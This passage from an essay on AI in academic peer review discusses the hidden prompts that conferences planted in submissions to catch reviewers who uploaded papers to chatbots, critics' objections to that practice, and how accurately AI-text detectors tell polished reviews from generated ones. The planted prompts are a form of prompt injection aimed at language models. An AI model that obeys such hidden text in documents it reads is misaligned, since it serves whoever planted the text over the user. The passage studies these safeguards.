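NeurIPS used a similar check in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the complaints that followed. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that the trap "presumes bad faith" and argued that treating reviewers as suspects damages the relationship that reviewing depends on.

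Auer also described a more concrete harm. Auer initially rejected a paper that contained hidden text, assuming that the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviews, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading an online discussion. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the authors, but other reviewers may have penalised authors without asking. ICML's one-in-10,000 figure covers reviewers whom the check wrongly flags. It does not count authors who are blamed for text that the organisers inserted. Telling all reviewers that the conference may add such text would remove much of this risk.

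Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review and blames reviewers too much. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from AI. Opinions were more mixed in Kim and colleagues' survey, where several respondents praised ICML's check, but many wanted conferences to hold reviewers accountable for what they sign and spend less effort policing the tools they use.

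The objection about trust is weaker at ICML than Auer's wording suggests. Reviewers there could state which policy they preferred, and the conference did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy. The organisers were checking whether reviewers had kept to a policy they had agreed to a few months earlier.

### Why detectors confuse polishing with generation

ICML did not base its penalties on general AI-text detectors. Results from Saha and colleagues give venues that permit polishing a strong reason to avoid detector-based penalties. They took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce versions with different amounts of machine help. The table shows the share of reviews that two commercial detectors labelled "AI" in the harder of two test sets.

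| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote it from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Same, with extra reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Model polished a person's full review | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Person wrote it alone | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Detectors analyze only the finished text. Some calculate how predictable each word is to a language model, and others learn the differences between human text and AI versions of it. Both kinds rely on phrasing, and polishing a review with AI replaces some of the reviewer's phrasing with the model's while preserving the argument.

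Some models rewrite more than others. Pangram labelled 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. The two detectors also differ in how they separate human from mixed text. Pangram called 74.7% of the polished reviews human-written, while GPTZero called 10.5% human-written and most of the rest mixed. A reviewer who followed a polishing-only rule could therefore come under suspicion with one detector but not the other.

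Sometimes the model adds content while polishing a review, and a generous word limit in the request makes this more likely. Pangram labelled around a fifth of such reviews as AI. A reviewer who intended only to fix the grammar might not notice that the model had added an objection.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether the paper under review could help identify AI-generated reviews. Giving it to Fast-DetectGPT, an open-source detector, caught slightly more generated reviews but raised false alarms on polished ones from 4.6% to 9.5%. Comparing reviews with AI-written ones of the same paper showed differences on average, but too much overlap to classify individual reviews.

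Even if a detector wrongly flags only 3% of honest reviewers, many of its accusations can be false when cheating is rare. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 reviews are AI-polished and 50 are fully AI-generated, and that Pangram flags 3.1% of the polished reviews and 98% of the generated ones. It then flags about 19 honest reviewers and 49 dishonest ones, so 28% of the accusations are false. If only ten reviews are generated, about two-thirds of the accusations are false.

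In 2026, ICLR used detectors to flag suspicious reviews but acted only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as false claims or invented references. Authors could send such evidence to the chairs in confidence. This approach targets over-reliance more directly than a ban does, because it penalises reviewers for passing on false statements rather than for using a tool. It can't catch a reviewer whose draft was accurate but missed the paper's main flaw.

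### A procedure for one paper

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method lets image classifiers learn from half as many labelled examples. Some of the paper's test images also appear in the training data, which is a serious flaw. Its main baseline is in the appendix. The table shows how a conference reviewing this paper could combine the better-supported safeguards, and which steps nobody appears to have tested in peer review.

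| Step | What happens with this paper | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own assessment | The reviewer reads the paper, notes the shared images and an unclear proof, and gives a score of 3. The form locks this version. | Mixed results in medicine. **Untested** as a locked step in reviewing. |
| 2. Model's list | The conference's model then lists six possible flaws with page references and no score. One is that the baseline is missing. | AAAI-26 used AI reviews without scores. **Untested** in this order. |
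| 3. Decision on each point | The reviewer finds the baseline in the appendix and rejects that point. They accept three others and mark two "can't judge". | Students in the FactReview experiment did something similar. **Untested** with planted errors. |
| 4. Final review | The reviewer writes up the accepted points, lowers the score to 2 and explains the change in a sentence. | **Untested.** |
| 5. Area chair | The chair sees both versions and the decisions on each point, and asks another reviewer about the two uncertain ones. | ICLR 2027 collects similar records but has published no results. **Untested.** |

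The model's list omits the shared images. A reviewer who started from the list might have overlooked them, but this one had already recorded the criticism. If the reviewer had missed them too, none of the five steps would have exposed the flaw, and catching it would have been left to the paper's other reviewers.

Step 4 is deliberately less strict than ICLR's rule on mismatches because changing a score after learning of a real error is good reviewing. A one-sentence reason lets the chair see whether such an error prompted the change. The "can't judge" option in step 3 answers CHI's question about disagreement, and it means that a reviewer who is unsure about a point doesn't have to either endorse or delete it.

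The procedure doesn't save time. Checking six points at three minutes each takes 18 minutes, on top of the time the reviewer has already spent writing the review. For someone with five papers, that is an extra hour and a half.

### Workload, matching and rewards

Reviewers who are already behind are unlikely to spend that time well. When Kim and colleagues asked how conferences could help people write good reviews and keep ownership of them, the 826 respondents most often said workload should change. They wanted fewer papers per reviewer, papers closer to their expertise and better rewards.

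Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use also blamed their workload, but that may be an excuse, and a survey can't show that lighter loads would reduce over-reliance. A conference could test this by randomly assigning some reviewers three papers and others six. The best experimental support for lighter loads comes from Zhi, Kumar and Lee's essay-writing study, in which starting without a chatbot helped people with plenty of time and hurt those in a hurry. If reviewing works the same way, requiring reviewers to start without AI could backfire unless they have enough time.

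Reviewers' workloads are hard to reduce. ICML would need about 13,000 more reviewers to lower its average from 5.2 reviews per reviewer to three. Rejecting a fifth of papers before review would lower the average only to 4.2.

CHI 2027 is trying both approaches. Software flags papers that might not deserve a full review, and chairs check each one before rejecting it. Each submission's authors must also contribute four completed reviews between them, and a named reviewer who fails to deliver loses their own submissions. The number of reviews then grows with the number of papers, but more people review because they have to. Such reviewers may be the most tempted to delegate. They made up 398 of the 506 reviewers ICML flagged, but we can't tell whether they behaved worse without knowing their share of all reviewers under the ban.

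Better matching addresses a different cause of over-reliance, which is reviewers' unfamiliarity with a paper's topic. Specialists can recognise a false claim about novelty and have less need for a model to explain the paper. CHI is also piloting a tool for matching papers with reviewers and area chairs. But matching a paper to an expert requires having one in the reviewer pool, and fast-growing fields have the fewest experienced reviewers per submission.

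Respondents wanted recognition, free registration or credit towards a reviewer's reputation, so that reviewing would feel less like "an unpaid tax on doing research". ICML already gives its top reviewers awards and free registration, but deciding who deserves them is difficult. Area chairs tend to rate longer reviews more highly, so an award based on their ratings might go to someone who checked very little. Having an expert check a few claims from each candidate's reviews would be fairer but would add to the workload.

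Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 307 CHI reviewers whose main reasons for reviewing were to encourage good research, give back to the community and learn about new work. Kim and colleagues worry that a flood of AI-generated manuscripts with little author oversight will weaken those motives, and they suggest limiting submissions per author as one remedy. Someone who reviews to help other researchers has little reason to read a manuscript closely if its authors may not have done so.
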